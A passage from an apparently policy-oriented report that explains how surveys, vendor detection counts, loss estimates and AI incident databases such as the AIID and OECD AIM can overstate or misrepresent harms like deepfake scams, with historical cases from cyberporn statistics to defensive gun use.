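| All internet traffic | Under 0.5%, according to critics; 2.5%, according to Rimm |
| Sites examined on the World Wide Web | 9 of 11,576, or 0.08% |

*Time*'s article applied the 83.5 percent only to the image groups and also printed the 3 percent. But the cover showed a shocked child at a keyboard, and the article did not make clear that the 917,410 items came from a different source. On June 26 Senator Charles Grassley combined the two samples in a speech printed in the Congressional Record as *Cyberporn* (1995). He told the Senate that researchers had surveyed 900,000 images and that 83.5 percent of "all computerized photographs available on the Internet" were pornographic. He stressed that the study came from Carnegie Mellon and not from a religious organization.

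Grassley was promoting his own bill, S. 892. The Senate had approved the Communications Decency Act by 84 votes to 16 on June 14, before the *Time* story appeared, so the figure cannot explain that vote. But it entered the debate, which continued until the act became law in February 1996. Rosenberg noted that Ralph Reed of the Christian Coalition was campaigning for restrictions without mentioning the smaller shares.

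Critics attacked the study within days. Mike Godwin, a lawyer at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, pointed out that most of the data came from 68 adult bulletin boards, and compared this to judging all print from Times Square's adult bookstores. Two Vanderbilt professors, Hoffman and Novak (1995), posted a longer rebuttal on the web, *A Detailed Analysis of the Conceptual, Logical, and Methodological Flaws*. Donna Hoffman told ClariNews (1995) that Grassley's statement was a direct result of the cover story, which had given the study credibility it did not deserve.

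The critics' figure for traffic was probably too low. They multiplied the 3 percent of Usenet messages by Usenet's 11.5 percent share of internet traffic to get about 0.35 percent. But image files are much larger than text messages, so images took up more than 3 percent of Usenet's traffic. Rosenberg, who was otherwise sympathetic to the critics, found Rimm's argument for 2.5 percent persuasive. That is about seven times the critics' result but far below 83.5 percent.

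Philip Elmer-DeWitt, who wrote the *Time* story, defended it in July 1995 by citing the reputations of the university and the law journal. In Fortune (2015), he quoted a *Time* researcher who remembered the study as "shameful, fear-mongering and unscientific". The Supreme Court struck down the act's main restrictions on indecent material in 1997, in a case where Hoffman had testified as an expert, according to her *Declaration of Expert Witness Donna Hoffman*.

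The Justice Department later commissioned its own count while defending a successor law, the Child Online Protection Act. Its statistician found sexually explicit material on about 1 percent of web pages, according to a news story reposted by The Gadget Story as *Only 1 percent of Web pages have porn* (2006). That result describes web pages in 2006, so it does not correct Rimm's figure for Usenet pictures in 1995. It also would not have settled the argument over children, because 1 percent of the web was still millions of pages, and a child could find one with a search engine.

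## Judging surveys, vendors' detection counts and loss estimates

Pollsters can avoid the problem of searching only certain websites by drawing respondents at random from the whole population. But when a harm is rare, their figure can still be many times too high, because a small share of mistaken answers can outnumber the true ones.

Suppose a pollster asks 5,000 people whether a scammer has ever called them using a cloned voice, and this has happened to 0.1 percent, or 5 of them. All 5 say yes. Of the other 4,995, 1 percent also say yes because they misread the question, misremember a call or click at random, which adds about 50. The pollster counts about 55 and reports a rate of 1.1 percent, eleven times the true one. A larger sample would not correct this, because about 550 of 50,000 respondents would say yes, which is still 1.1 percent.

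The general formula is:

**share answering yes = p × s + (1 − p) × f**

Here p is the true share of people affected, s is the share of affected people who say yes, and f is the share of unaffected people who say yes by mistake. In the example, the share of respondents who say yes is 0.001 × 1 + 0.999 × 0.01, or about 0.011. A survey overstates a harm when the mistaken yeses, (1 − p) × f, outnumber the affected people who say no, p × (1 − s). The table keeps f at 1 percent and varies p.

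| True rate | Reported rate if every victim says yes | Reported rate if half of victims say no |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.1% (11 times too high) | 1.05% (10.5 times too high) |
| 1% | 2.0% (twice too high) | 1.5% (1.5 times too high) |
| 10% | 10.9% (nearly right) | 5.9% (too low) |
| 50% | 50.5% (nearly right) | 25.5% (half the true rate) |

If 1 percent of non-victims wrongly report an incident, a survey's estimate of a rare experience can be ten times too high, even if half the victims hide what happened. The same error rate hardly matters for a common experience, where victims' silence is the bigger problem.

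### Defensive gun use

Criminologists have argued over this error since the 1990s in a dispute over how often Americans use guns to defend themselves. In 1993 Gary Kleck and Marc Gertz surveyed nearly 5,000 adults by telephone and estimated 2.5 million defensive gun uses a year. That is about 22 times the estimate of roughly 116,000 from the National Crime Victimization Survey, for which the Census Bureau interviews about 100,000 people (National Research Council, *Firearms and Violence*, 2005).

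The estimate of 2.5 million gun uses came from about 66 respondents, or 1.33 percent of the sample, so each of them added nearly 39,000 to the national total. The victimization survey's figure corresponds to only three such respondents. Wrong answers from the other 63, an error rate of about 1.3 percent, would explain the whole gap between the two estimates.

David Hemenway, a public health researcher at Harvard, made this argument in 1997. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Gun Threats and Self-Defense Gun Use* summarizes the idea he borrowed from epidemiology, that when a test for a rare disease is slightly inaccurate, most of the people who test positive are healthy. In one of his examples, a sample of 5,000 includes 2 real gun users, but 64 other people also say yes, so the survey counts 66. He also compared the survey's results with other data. The results implied more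 defensive gun uses during burglaries than the victimization survey's total for burglaries of occupied homes. They also implied about 207,000 cases a year in which the defender believed they had shot someone.

Kleck and Gertz (1997), in *The Illegitimacy of One-Sided Speculation*, replied that Hemenway had assumed his error rate rather than measured it. They agreed that some respondents give false answers but said that only the balance between false yeses and false nos matters. To invent a gun use, a respondent had to give as many as 19 consistent answers over the phone, while hiding one took a single "no". Many defenders also had a reason to hide it because they possessed the gun illegally. As for the burglaries and shootings, they argued that the victimization survey misses many crimes and that wounded criminals often avoid hospitals.

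They offered their own example, in which 48 of 96 real gun users in a sample of 5,000 stay silent and only 10 other people falsely say yes. They wrote that such a survey would produce an estimate of 1.32 percent, as theirs had, when the true rate was 1.92 percent. The correct figure is 1.16 percent (58 yeses out of 5,000), but the example still shows that a survey can also underestimate a rare event.

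Their best evidence came from drug tests. In a study of 114 people under arrest, 85 tested positive for cocaine, and 61 of them had denied using it. None of the 29 who tested negative had claimed to use it. This is good evidence that people hide illegal behavior, but 29 people are too few to rule out false claims at a rate of 1.3 percent. In another study they cited, 1 of 86 subjects reported drug use that a hair test did not confirm. That puts the rate of unconfirmed claims at 1.2 percent or more, close to the rate that would explain the gap.

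Part of the gap comes from the questions. Kleck and Gertz asked everyone about using a gun for protection. The government's interviewers first ask whether people were victims of certain crimes, then ask victims what they did to protect themselves, without mentioning guns. In an experiment described by the National Research Council, researchers asked 3,006 people both sets of questions, and the government's version produced a third as many reports. If that result held nationally, wording would account for a factor of three and leave a factor of about seven unexplained.

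Repeating the survey did not settle the argument. Another national telephone survey gave 2.45 million defensive gun uses, which Kleck and Gertz took as strong confirmation. But Philip Cook and Jens Ludwig analyzed that survey in *Defensive Gun Uses* and warned that a few false reports could inflate the estimate substantially, even if everyone who had really used a gun in self-defense kept quiet. A second survey with the same weakness would produce the same error. The National Research Council knew of no factual basis for deciding which side was right about reporting errors. The research organization RAND later judged 2.5 million "not plausible" but thought the government's figure was probably too low, according to The Trace (2022).

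Officials still use both numbers. In August 2026 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) put defensive gun use estimates back on its website, according to American Rifleman's *CDC Restores Basic Armed Citizen Data* (2026). NRA-ILA (2026), the lobbying arm of the National Rifle Association, reports that the CDC gives a range of 60,000 to 2.5 million uses a year. The range fairly reflects the disagreement, but a legislator can pick either end. Kleck and Gertz themselves wrote that high estimates are no obstacle to moderate gun controls and matter mainly as an argument against banning guns. Legislators may therefore not need to settle the dispute to decide on a background check bill.

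### Nearly 240 schools with shootings

The same error can distort a count that covers a whole population. For the 2015–16 school year, the US Education Department required all of the country's more than 96,000 public schools to state whether they had experienced a shooting. In 2018 it reported that nearly 240 had. For NPR's *The School Shootings That Weren’t*, reporters contacted all of the nearly 240 schools over three months and could confirm only 11 incidents.

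In 161 cases, the school or district said that no shooting had happened or could not confirm one. In at least four more, the incident did not meet the department's definition. About a quarter of the schools did not reply. Even if all of them had had a shooting, the total would be about 70, so the published figure was probably at least three times too high.

The mistakes were mundane. Cleveland's school district had entered 37 on the wrong line of the form. The number belonged on the line for schools with cases of students possessing a knife or a firearm. A district in Ventura, California, appeared to have had 26 shootings, but an official there told NPR that "someone pushed the wrong button". These two districts account for more than a quarter of the national figure. Another school had reported a toy cap gun on a bus. The 161 wrong or doubtful reports amount to about one school in 600, a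 lower error rate than most surveys achieve.

The department's total was much too high, but it also missed real shootings. Everytown for Gun Safety, which campaigns for gun control, had found 29 in news reports from roughly the same school year, and only seven of those schools were on the government's list. The two lists used different definitions, but that probably doesn't explain all 22 omissions.

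When the Santa Monica-Malibu district tried to withdraw four reported shootings that had never happened, the department said the deadline for corrections had passed a few weeks earlier. It planned to add notes to the data but not to republish its report. Anyone who relies on a count like this should therefore check the data files as well as the report for later corrections.

### One in four adults and the cloned voice

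In April 2023 the antivirus company McAfee paid for an online survey of 7,054 adults in seven countries. McAfee said in its press release that a quarter of them had "experienced some kind of AI voice scam". According to McAfee's *Beware the Artificial Impostor* (2023), the question was "Have you or someone you know experienced an AI Voice Scam?", and 10 percent answered that it had happened to them, while 15 percent said it had happened to someone they knew.

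Only the 10 percent describes the respondents' own experience. The 15 percent can't be added to it, because many people may know the same victim. Suppose scammers had targeted 1 percent of the population, and each respondent would hear if any of 15 friends and relatives had been targeted. The chance of knowing at least one victim would be 1 − 0.99¹⁵, or 14 percent, which is close to the 15 percent who said they knew one.

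The 10 percent figure has a different weakness, because it depends on respondents knowing whether a voice was cloned. In the same survey, 35 percent said they could not tell a clone from a real voicemail, and another 35 percent did not know whether they could. Long before voice cloning, scammers called grandparents and pretended to be grandchildren in trouble, and some victims swore that the voice was right. Someone who had such a call in 2019 and read about cloning in 2023 might reasonably answer yes. The survey could also have missed cloned calls, because 36 percent of respondents had never heard of AI voice scams and would probably not have recognized one.

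The report presents five testimonials as those of people who "have experienced an AI voice scam". According to a footnote, McAfee took them from readers' comments on a Federal Trade Commission article, so they are not evidence about the survey's respondents. One describes several "Grandma" calls but nothing that would distinguish an AI voice from an ordinary impostor.

The formula shows how much mistaken answers can inflate the reported rate. If every real target said yes and 5 percent of everyone else wrongly said yes too, a reported rate of 10 percent would mean a true rate of 5.3 percent. If 9 percent of everyone else wrongly said yes, the true rate would be 1.1 percent. Nobody measured how often people answered wrongly in this survey, but false answers can be common in online polls. In a 2022 experiment by the Pew Research Center, 12 percent of respondents under 30 in an opt-in online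 poll claimed to be licensed to operate a nuclear submarine.

McAfee's *The State of the Scamiverse 2025* (2025) reports, from people's own counts, that the average American is the target of three deepfake videos a day, or about 1,100 a year. People would leave out any deepfake that fooled them and include any real video they mistook for one. A few very high answers could also raise the average.

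The OECD's AIM entry *AI Deepfake Voice Scams Target 1 in 4 Americans* (2026), which summarizes a news article, repeats a more recent claim that deepfake voice calls targeted one in four Americans in the past year. This figure is easier to interpret than McAfee's because it is limited to one year. But one in four is about 65 million adults, and no phone company or police force identifies cloned voices on that scale, so the figure almost certainly depends on whether people believed the voices they heard were cloned.

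The Pew and Gallup surveys in the House Financial Services Committee's July report avoid some of these problems, partly because both organizations recruit most of their respondents at random. In a 2025 survey about online scams, Pew asked people about specific experiences, such as whether they had bought something online that never arrived. A respondent can answer that accurately without knowing how the scammer worked. The results can support a law about scams in general, but they cannot show how many of the scams involved AI.

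### Detection counts

Security companies can look for deepfakes directly instead of asking people to recognize them. In November 2023 Onfido, which checks identity documents and selfies for banks and other businesses, reported that deepfake attempts had risen 3,000 percent in a year. That could mean that 10 attempts became 310 or that 10,000 became 310,000. If the baseline was small enough, a single gang testing one bank's app for a week could have produced the whole rise.

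The number a company detects also depends on how many checks it carries out and how good its software is. In this invented example, all three change at once:

| | First year | Second year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 3 times |
| Real deepfakes per million checks | 50 | 129 | 2.6 times |
| Share of deepfakes the software catches | 20% | 80% | 4 times |
| **Deepfakes detected** | **10** | **310** | **31 times** |

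The company could truthfully announce a 3,000 percent rise, even though deepfakes were only 2.6 times as common per check. Its counts would also be too low, because the software missed 40 deepfakes in the first year and 77 in the second. A vendor figure can understate the number of attacks while greatly overstating their growth.

New customers can also change a vendor's attack rate. If a vendor that mainly served landlords signs up several cryptocurrency exchanges, its rate will rise because exchanges attract more fraud, even if neither landlords nor exchanges are being attacked more often than before.

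The example assumes no false alarms. If the software wrongly flagged one genuine selfie in 10,000, it would add about 300 to the second year's count and nearly double it. Amazon's scanner for abuse images, with its million false alarms, is an extreme example. A detector may work well for blocking suspicious logins, where a false alarm delays a customer by a few minutes, but be useless for counting attacks.

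A total is more useful than a percentage. Entrust, which bought Onfido in 2024, later reported a deepfake attempt every five minutes, or about 105,000 a year, which at least shows that the company was no longer dealing with a handful of cases. To calculate a rate, a reader would also need to know the number of checks and whether one person who tried the same fake 50 times counted once or 50 times.

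### How one answer can add $10 billion

Surveys of financial losses have all the problems of surveys about rare events, and a few very large losses can also distort their estimates. Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley, then researchers at Microsoft, explained why in *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (2011). If 1,000 respondents represent 200 million adults, each one stands for 200,000 people. One respondent who claims to have lost $50,000 therefore adds $10 billion to the national estimate.

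Suppose that nine other respondents lost $200 each and everyone else lost nothing:

| Respondents | Loss each | Added to the national estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 990 | $0 | $0 |
| 9 | $200 | $360 million |
| 1 | $50,000 | $10 billion |
| **Total** | | **$10.36 billion** |

One person accounts for 97 percent of the total. If that person really lost $5,000 and typed an extra zero, the correct estimate would be $1.36 billion. Exaggerations do not cancel out, because nobody can report a loss below zero to balance someone else's extra $45,000. In its 2006 survey of identity theft, the Federal Trade Commission left out two respondents' answers that would have added $37 billion, more than everyone else's losses combined.

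An honest survey can also produce an estimate that is far too low. If one adult in 10,000 lost $50,000, those losses would total $1 billion nationally. About nine in ten surveys of 1,000 people would include none of these victims and so miss the losses entirely. The rest would include at least one victim and put the losses at $10 billion or more, at least ten times the true figure.

McAfee reported that 11 percent of American victims of AI voice scams had lost between $5,000 and $15,000. If "victims" means the 14 percent of 1,009 American respondents who said such a scam had happened to them, the figure is based on about 15 people. Applying these percentages to roughly 260 million adults implies that 4 million people lost that much, for a total of at least $20 billion. In the same report, McAfee put reported US losses from all impostor scams at $2.6 billion for 2022. Victims leave most losses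 unreported, so losses from all impostor scams could conceivably total $20 billion. But the $20 billion implied here would come only from voice-cloning victims who lost $5,000 to $15,000, only months after McAfee says it first observed the threat.

### Deloitte's forecast and the FBI's totals

Journalists and companies often cite the consulting firm Deloitte as forecasting that AI fraud will cost Americans $40 billion by 2027. In *Generative AI is expected to magnify the risk of deepfakes and other fraud in banking* (2024), the Deloitte Center for Financial Services predicted that generative AI could enable fraud losses to reach that sum, up from $12.3 billion in 2023. The baseline cannot be AI fraud alone, because it is almost the same as the $12.5 billion that the FBI recorded for internet crime of every kind that year.

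The forecast looks quite different next to the FBI's totals for all internet crime and for complaints that mention AI:

| Year | Steady growth from $12.3 billion to $40 billion | All losses reported to the FBI | Losses in complaints that mention AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $12.3 billion | $12.5 billion | Not recorded |
| 2024 | $16.5 billion | $16.6 billion | Not recorded |
| 2025 | $22.2 billion | $20.9 billion | $0.89 billion |
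| 2027 | $40 billion | | |

Deloitte's $40 billion forecast has been fairly accurate so far if it is applied to all internet crime, although losses grew by 26 percent in 2025 and would have to grow by 38 percent a year to reach that total. For the forecast to be right about AI fraud alone, the AI-related losses the FBI reports would have to grow 45-fold in two years.

It is also unclear how much of the growth Deloitte should attribute to AI. Reported losses rose from $6.9 billion in 2021 to $12.5 billion in 2023, or about 35 percent a year, and generative AI tools were not widely available for the first part of that period. Reaching $40 billion from Deloitte's baseline takes growth of 34 percent a year. Simply continuing the earlier trend would have given almost the same forecast without any assumption about AI. (Deloitte gives the growth rate as 32 percent, which would lead to about $37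 billion.)

The FBI counted 22,364 AI-related complaints in 2025, with losses of $893 million. These made up 2.2 percent of all complaints and 4.3 percent of losses. This count of actual complaints is more useful than a forecast, but it still depends on victims mentioning AI.

Investment complaints make up 19 percent of the AI-related complaints but 71 percent of the reported losses, at an average of $145,000 each. Victims reported losing far less, just over $5 million, to "distress" scams, in which a caller poses as a relative in trouble. This is the crime in McAfee's survey, and even 25 times the reported amount would be about $125 million. Some victims go to the local police or the Federal Trade Commission instead, but it is hard to see how their losses could make up the difference between $125 million and $20 billion.

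The FBI assigns each complaint to one type of crime, but the types in its AI table add up to 13,496 complaints, about 8,900 fewer than the total. The losses in the matching table add up to about $95 million less than the total loss. Any percentage calculated from the table, such as the share of AI-related complaints that involve extortion, therefore depends on which total the analyst uses.

### The withdrawn ransomware paper

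Ransomware is software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. In 2025, researchers at MIT's Sloan School of Management and Safe Security, a company that sells cyber-risk management software, circulated a working paper titled *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race*. The paper examined more than 2,800 ransomware incidents and attributed about 80 percent of those in 2024 to groups that used AI.

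Even if that were right, it would not mean that criminals used AI in 80 percent of attacks. If a gang had once used a chatbot to translate a ransom note, all its attacks could be counted, including those that didn't involve AI. The paper's subtitle nevertheless called 80 percent of ransomware attacks "AI-driven".

Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher who tracks many of these groups, objected that the paper labeled almost every major gang an AI user without evidence. He added that it included Emotet, malware that had been inactive for years. MIT took the paper down in November 2025 and posted a notice that it was revising an early version. As with the retail theft figure, someone outside the organization found the problem after the number had spread.

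The FBI's data cannot establish what share of ransomware attacks use AI. Only 16 of the 3,611 ransomware complaints in 2025, or 0.4 percent, mention AI, but a hospital that finds its files locked usually cannot tell whether the attackers used AI to write their code or choose a target. The withdrawal leaves the share unknown, and it could be high. Investigators who seized a gang's computers or chat logs could find out whether that gang used AI, which would be a better start than another count of victims.

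### What vendors can see and what they should publish

Vendors have a good case for publishing their own numbers. When software blocks a deepfake at a bank's login page, there may be no victim and no crime report. Surveys miss attacks that respondents never noticed, and journalists rarely cover failed ones. A company that sees millions of logins a week can spot a new technique months before it appears in official statistics.

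Ransom payments show how much official figures can miss. The FBI recorded $32 million in ransomware losses for 2025 and warns that this figure is artificially low, partly because some victims report no amount. Chainalysis, which sells tools for tracing cryptocurrency, found about $814 million in ransom payments worldwide in 2024. The two figures cover different years and regions, so they are not directly comparable, but a 25-fold gap is too large to ignore. Like every vendor, Chainalysis has a commercial interest in the subject, but the payments leave a public record on the blockchain, so other researchers can check at least some of its work.

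Most detection counts leave no such record, so outsiders depend on what the vendor discloses. A company could make its figures usable with a statement like this invented one:

> For the 400 customers we served in both years, our software flagged 120 of 2 million identity checks in 2025 and 900 of 2.1 million in 2026. We count repeated attempts by the same person once. Reviewers confirmed 80 percent of a random sample of flags in each year. We changed our software in March 2026, and the new version found 30 more cases when we ran it on the 2025 checks.

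The rate of flagged checks rose about sevenfold, from 60 to 429 per million. With the 30 extra cases added to 2025, the rise is closer to sixfold. New customers cannot explain the rise, because the company compared the same 400 customers. The statement does not show how many deepfakes both versions of the software missed. The company could estimate that number by submitting test fakes of its own.

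A survey should come with the exact question, all the answer choices, the number of people behind each percentage and how the pollster recruited them. A survey-based loss estimate should also come with the largest individual answers and the total without them. Outsiders can find the problems with McAfee's "one in four" figure because McAfee published its question, its separate answers and its sample sizes.

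Vendors worried about helping criminals evade their software have a fair reason to keep its detection rules secret, but none of the numbers in the statement would show a criminal how to evade it. If a company considers even its customer count too sensitive, it could let a university or an auditor check the data and publish only the rates. A legislative committee can ask for the statement or the outside check before it prints a vendor's number.

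## Reading counts built from news reports

Vendors rarely let outsiders see the cases behind a detection count. The AI Incident Database (AIID) and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) publish their entries, so a reader can open a few dozen and judge what the total contains. But an event that no journalist covers is unlikely to appear in either one.

The AIID's and AIM's totals are far apart, although both draw mainly on news articles. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives 233 AIID incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025, a rise of 55 percent. AIM averaged 92 incidents a month in 2022 and 324 a month in 2025. Its total for 2025 was therefore about 3,900, nearly 11 times the AIID's.

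### From a news story to an AIID incident

An AIID incident record begins when someone submits a link, usually to a news article, through a form on the website. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that most contributors send in an article they happened to read, while some set up keyword alerts or search for cases. By about May 2026, the editors had received 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them from 123 named people.

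An editor then checks whether the event fits the AIID's definition. The standard of proof is low. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) notes that contributors may record a harm if they can make a "plausible argument" that it occurred.

Next, the editor decides whether the article describes a new incident or adds to an existing one. In March 2025 the AIID held 962 incidents and 4,743 reports about them, roughly five per incident, with 58 for one incident. Heavy coverage of a single event doesn't inflate the incident count as long as the editors recognize that the articles describe the same event.

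Deciding where one incident ends and another begins is harder. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) discusses the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which officials wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Editors could treat the scandal as one incident or each family's case as a separate one. They could not tell exactly when the algorithm came into use, or when the harm ended for families whose children had gone into foster care.

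Chatbots and translation tools raise the same problem because they can fail thousands of people in the same way. The AIID's editors proposed a separate label, "variant", for an event with the same cause, a similar harm and the same system as a known incident. This makes sense for a catalog meant to help engineers avoid repeating mistakes, since they learn little from the thousandth identical failure. But it makes the incident total a poor measure of how often the failure happens.

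### From the news to AIM

The OECD uses software for nearly all of this work. Its methodology page describes five steps:

1. Event Registry, a company that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day, groups articles about the same happening into an "event". AIM takes only the events tagged with AI topics, about 1,000 a day.
2. A small language model discards events that look irrelevant. A larger one reads a summary of each remaining event and labels it an incident, a hazard or unrelated.
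3. The models then label the individual articles, and the most common label wins. If two of three articles describe a danger and only one describes actual harm, AIM lists a hazard.
4. Another model writes the title and summary and fills in details such as the country and type of harm, using three articles from different outlets.
5. Software finds the ten most similar entries already in AIM, and a model decides whether the new event belongs with any of them.

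AIM collects articles about an event for four days. The OECD warns that articles published later are likely to be recorded as a separate event. Suppose a man dies after long conversations with a chatbot, his family sues three weeks later, and the company settles the following year. The AIID's editors would normally file all the coverage under one incident, but AIM could split it into three unless the model in the fifth step links the articles.

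The OECD's methodology page gives no error rates for the classification, but a comparable system shows what they might be. *RiskNet* (2026), a dataset of AI incidents built from news, used an automated classifier that found 76 percent of the reports it should have accepted. About 90 percent of the reports it did accept described relevant events. Out of 1,000 genuine reports, such a classifier would find about 760 and wrongly add about 80, so the total would be about 15 percent too low.

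AIM's search page also combines incidents with hazards unless the user sets a filter to show only incidents. On December 5, 2026, the OECD listed about 19,660 incidents and hazards together. Earlier that year, Mengesha and colleagues found 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, so hazards were more than a third of the total.

### Why totals for past years change

The AIID's totals for past years keep growing because editors date an incident by when it happened, as far as they can tell, not when someone submitted it. If a contributor sends in an old article about a wrongful arrest in 2021, the total for 2021 goes up by one.

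This makes it unfair to compare a recent year with an older one that contributors have had longer to fill in. The figures 233 and 362 may avoid the problem by accident. The previous edition of the AI Index, from April 2025, also gave 233 for 2024, so the newer edition seems to have reused that figure. If so, each count was made a few months after its year ended, which is fairer than comparing a fresh count for 2025 with an updated one for 2024.

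Even a correctly entered date can mislead, because the press often learns about harm late. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, combined records from the AIID, AIM and a third collection, the AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) Repository. For incidents where they knew both dates, the date in the database was a median of 117 days after the harm began. For a quarter of these incidents, the gap was at least 485 days, which puts the harm and its recorded date in different calendar years.

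AIM's past totals can also change because the OECD has been reclassifying earlier entries with the language models it introduced in November 2024 to replace older machine-learning methods. Until that work is finished, the rise from 92 incidents a month to 324 may partly reflect the change in method. Writers who cite either source should give the date they looked up the figure.

### Which events get in

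A few contributors submit most of the incidents. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, examined the 657 incidents in the AIID in May 2024 and found that six named submitters and the anonymous contributors together accounted for about 70 percent. One of the six was the AIAAIC Repository, so the two collections may share entries when they appear to confirm each other. Richards and colleagues report that the most prolific submitters are current or former AIID editors.

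By May 2024, Daniel Atherton had submitted 149 of the 902 incidents now credited to him. The roughly 750 he has added since then probably account for most of the database's growth over that period, so if he had taken a long leave in 2025, incidents might have appeared to fall.

The articles come mainly from American and British outlets. Agarwal and Nene found that *The Guardian* supplied the most reports (143), followed by *The Verge* and *The New York Times*. AIM covers more languages. The AI Incident Database (2026) acknowledges in its roundup for February to April that reporting in other languages is important to the record, because scammers often impersonate people only a local audience would recognize.

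Large companies also account for many of the incidents, with Tesla, Facebook and Google deploying the systems in 103 of the 657. Allmendinger and colleagues conclude that the databases overrepresent large, English-speaking organizations. A reporter is more likely to write about a mistake by Google than the same mistake by an obscure supplier. But the count alone does not prove bias, since a company with billions of users will probably cause more incidents than one with a few thousand.

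Journalists also prefer sudden and surprising events. Mengesha and colleagues contrast an American chatbot whose shocking answer goes viral with a credit-scoring model that penalizes certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English. The chatbot's answer will very likely enter a database. The credit-scoring model may harm far more people, but no single borrower can see the pattern, and the bank may replace the model before anyone investigates.

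Some entries may not be incidents. Agarwal and Nene questioned three of the six entries they looked at, including one about scientific journals that had published papers with AI-written introductions. All six came from the AIAAIC Repository, not the AIID, and that repository openly includes "controversies" as well as incidents. Six entries are too few to estimate an error rate. *RiskNet* screened 9,561 news reports from the AIID and AIAAIC and kept 6,124 as reports of specific events. The other 36 percent may be useful background, but counting every report as an event would inflate the total.

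### One victim or thousands

In 2018, a robot at an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey punctured a can of bear repellent. The accident sent 24 workers to the hospital, and another 30 needed treatment at the scene. It counts as one incident in the statistics, and so does a single wrongful arrest.

Mengesha and colleagues searched both databases for cases in which a chatbot had encouraged an American user's suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or had failed to discourage them. They used a language model to match AIID entries and estimate how many conversations each one represented, then inspected the results themselves.

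| What they counted | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching AIM entries | 8 | 77 |
| Individual cases in AIM, without duplicates and general stories | 1 | 3 |
| Matching AIID entries | 2 | 12 |
| Individual cases in the AIID | 2 | 6 |
| Conversations represented by the AIID entries | 2 | 10,014 to 110,025 |

The 77 AIM entries contained only three separate cases because many articles covered the same deaths and lawsuits, while others discussed the danger in general. The AIID had fewer duplicates, but its 12 entries included three safety tests and three broader accounts. One of these accounts covered OpenAI's statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking. That entry and another about harmful chatbot characters accounted for nearly all of the estimated conversations.

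The same year's news supports a threefold, sixfold or at least 5,000-fold rise, depending on the row. None of the rows gives a good estimate of how many people chatbots harmed. The three cases in AIM are only those that reached the press, and the 110,025 figure depends on a language model's reading of a few general articles. A legislator who hears that "incidents" rose from 8 to 77 should ask how many different people they involved.

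### More deepfake incidents than AI incidents

Surfshark counted 580 deepfake incidents in the first half of 2025. It says it used the AIID, which had only 362 incidents of every kind for the whole year. Even if all 362 had been deepfakes from the first six months, at least 218 of Surfshark's incidents must have come from another source or a different way of counting.

Surfshark's *Deepfake fraud caused financial losses nearing $900 million* combines data from the AIID and Resemble AI. According to its method note, it includes any case in which someone generated a fake video, image or audio recording and the media covered it. The note does not give the number of cases from each source, so readers cannot tell from it how many of the 580 cases would meet the AIID's definition.

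Surfshark also reports that deepfake incidents rose from 150 in all of 2024 to 580 in six months of 2025. If Resemble AI collected cases more thoroughly in 2025 than before, part of that increase reflects better collection. The AIID's total rose much more slowly, by 55 percent from 2024 to 2025, though deepfake incidents could have grown faster than other incidents.

Resemble AI's own figures are harder to reconcile. It reported 2,031 verified deepfake incidents in the third quarter of 2025, more than five times the AIID's total for the year. Yet the company's later figure for all of 2025, as quoted by DeepStrike, was 1,567, fewer than it had reported for that one quarter. Resemble AI may have removed duplicates, tightened its checks or changed what it calls an incident, but until it explains the difference, neither figure is reliable enough to show a trend.

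Surfshark also uses "deepfake" broadly. Its $897 million in losses includes $10 million in royalties that people earned by passing off AI-generated music as ordinary recordings, which may be fraud but need not involve impersonating anyone. The total also includes $139 million attributed to fraudsters who used deepfakes to get past identity checks. Surfshark's main example involves more than 1,100 attempted loan applications and over 1,000 fake accounts, with "potential losses in Indonesia alone" of $138.5 million. Nearly all of the $139 million therefore appears to be potential losses, which Surfshark adds to actual losses. It would be wrong to write that deepfakes cost nearly $900 million "according to the AI Incident Database", because the total is Surfshark's and appears to include money that nobody lost.

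### New York's crime wave against the elderly

In late 1976, New York's three daily newspapers and five local television stations reported a surge of violence against older people. The stories ran for about seven weeks and spread to the national news. The suspects were typically teenagers with long juvenile records. The mayor blamed the juvenile justice system, and the police assigned more officers to the Senior Citizens Robbery Unit.

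The sociologist Mark Fishman was studying the city's newsrooms at the time. In *Crime Waves as Ideology* (1978), he compared the coverage with police statistics and found no matching surge. Police recorded 19 percent fewer murders of older people than in the previous year. Other crimes against them had risen, but so had crime against everyone else. Homicides made up 28 percent of the crimes against older people in the stories he examined, but less than 1 percent of those in police records.

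The crimes were real. Fishman explains that officers in the robbery unit, who felt their work needed more support, gave leads to a newspaper reporter preparing articles on the subject, and other newsrooms picked up the theme. Editors sorting through dozens of crimes each day looked for ones that fitted a story their audience already knew, so an attack that might have gone unmentioned in September became news in November. The police, who chose which crimes to send to newsrooms over their news wire, began to favor attacks on older people because reporters wanted those stories. Each new report then seemed to confirm the wave.

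State legislators introduced bills to let judges see juvenile records at sentencing, require prison sentences for violence against older people, and deny juvenile status to offenders aged 16 to 19 who attacked them. Both houses passed the proposals, but Governor Hugh Carey vetoed them in August 1977, nine months after the coverage had died down. In a Harris poll that spring, 60 percent of respondents thought that assaults on older people were increasing in their area.

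A database built from the New York papers in 1976 could have shown a false trend even if every entry was accurate. AI incident databases could produce a similar loop between news coverage and incident counts. The AIID's roundup says that deepfake scams are prominent in the news and therefore in its intake, and that *The Guardian* took up the AIID's earlier analysis of deepfake fraud for an article in February 2026. Contributors can submit such articles, and *The Guardian* was the AIID's most common source in 2024. Nobody has shown that this inflated the number of scams on record. Deepfake fraud may be growing as fast as the coverage suggests, but the coverage alone can't establish that.

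### Counting road rage

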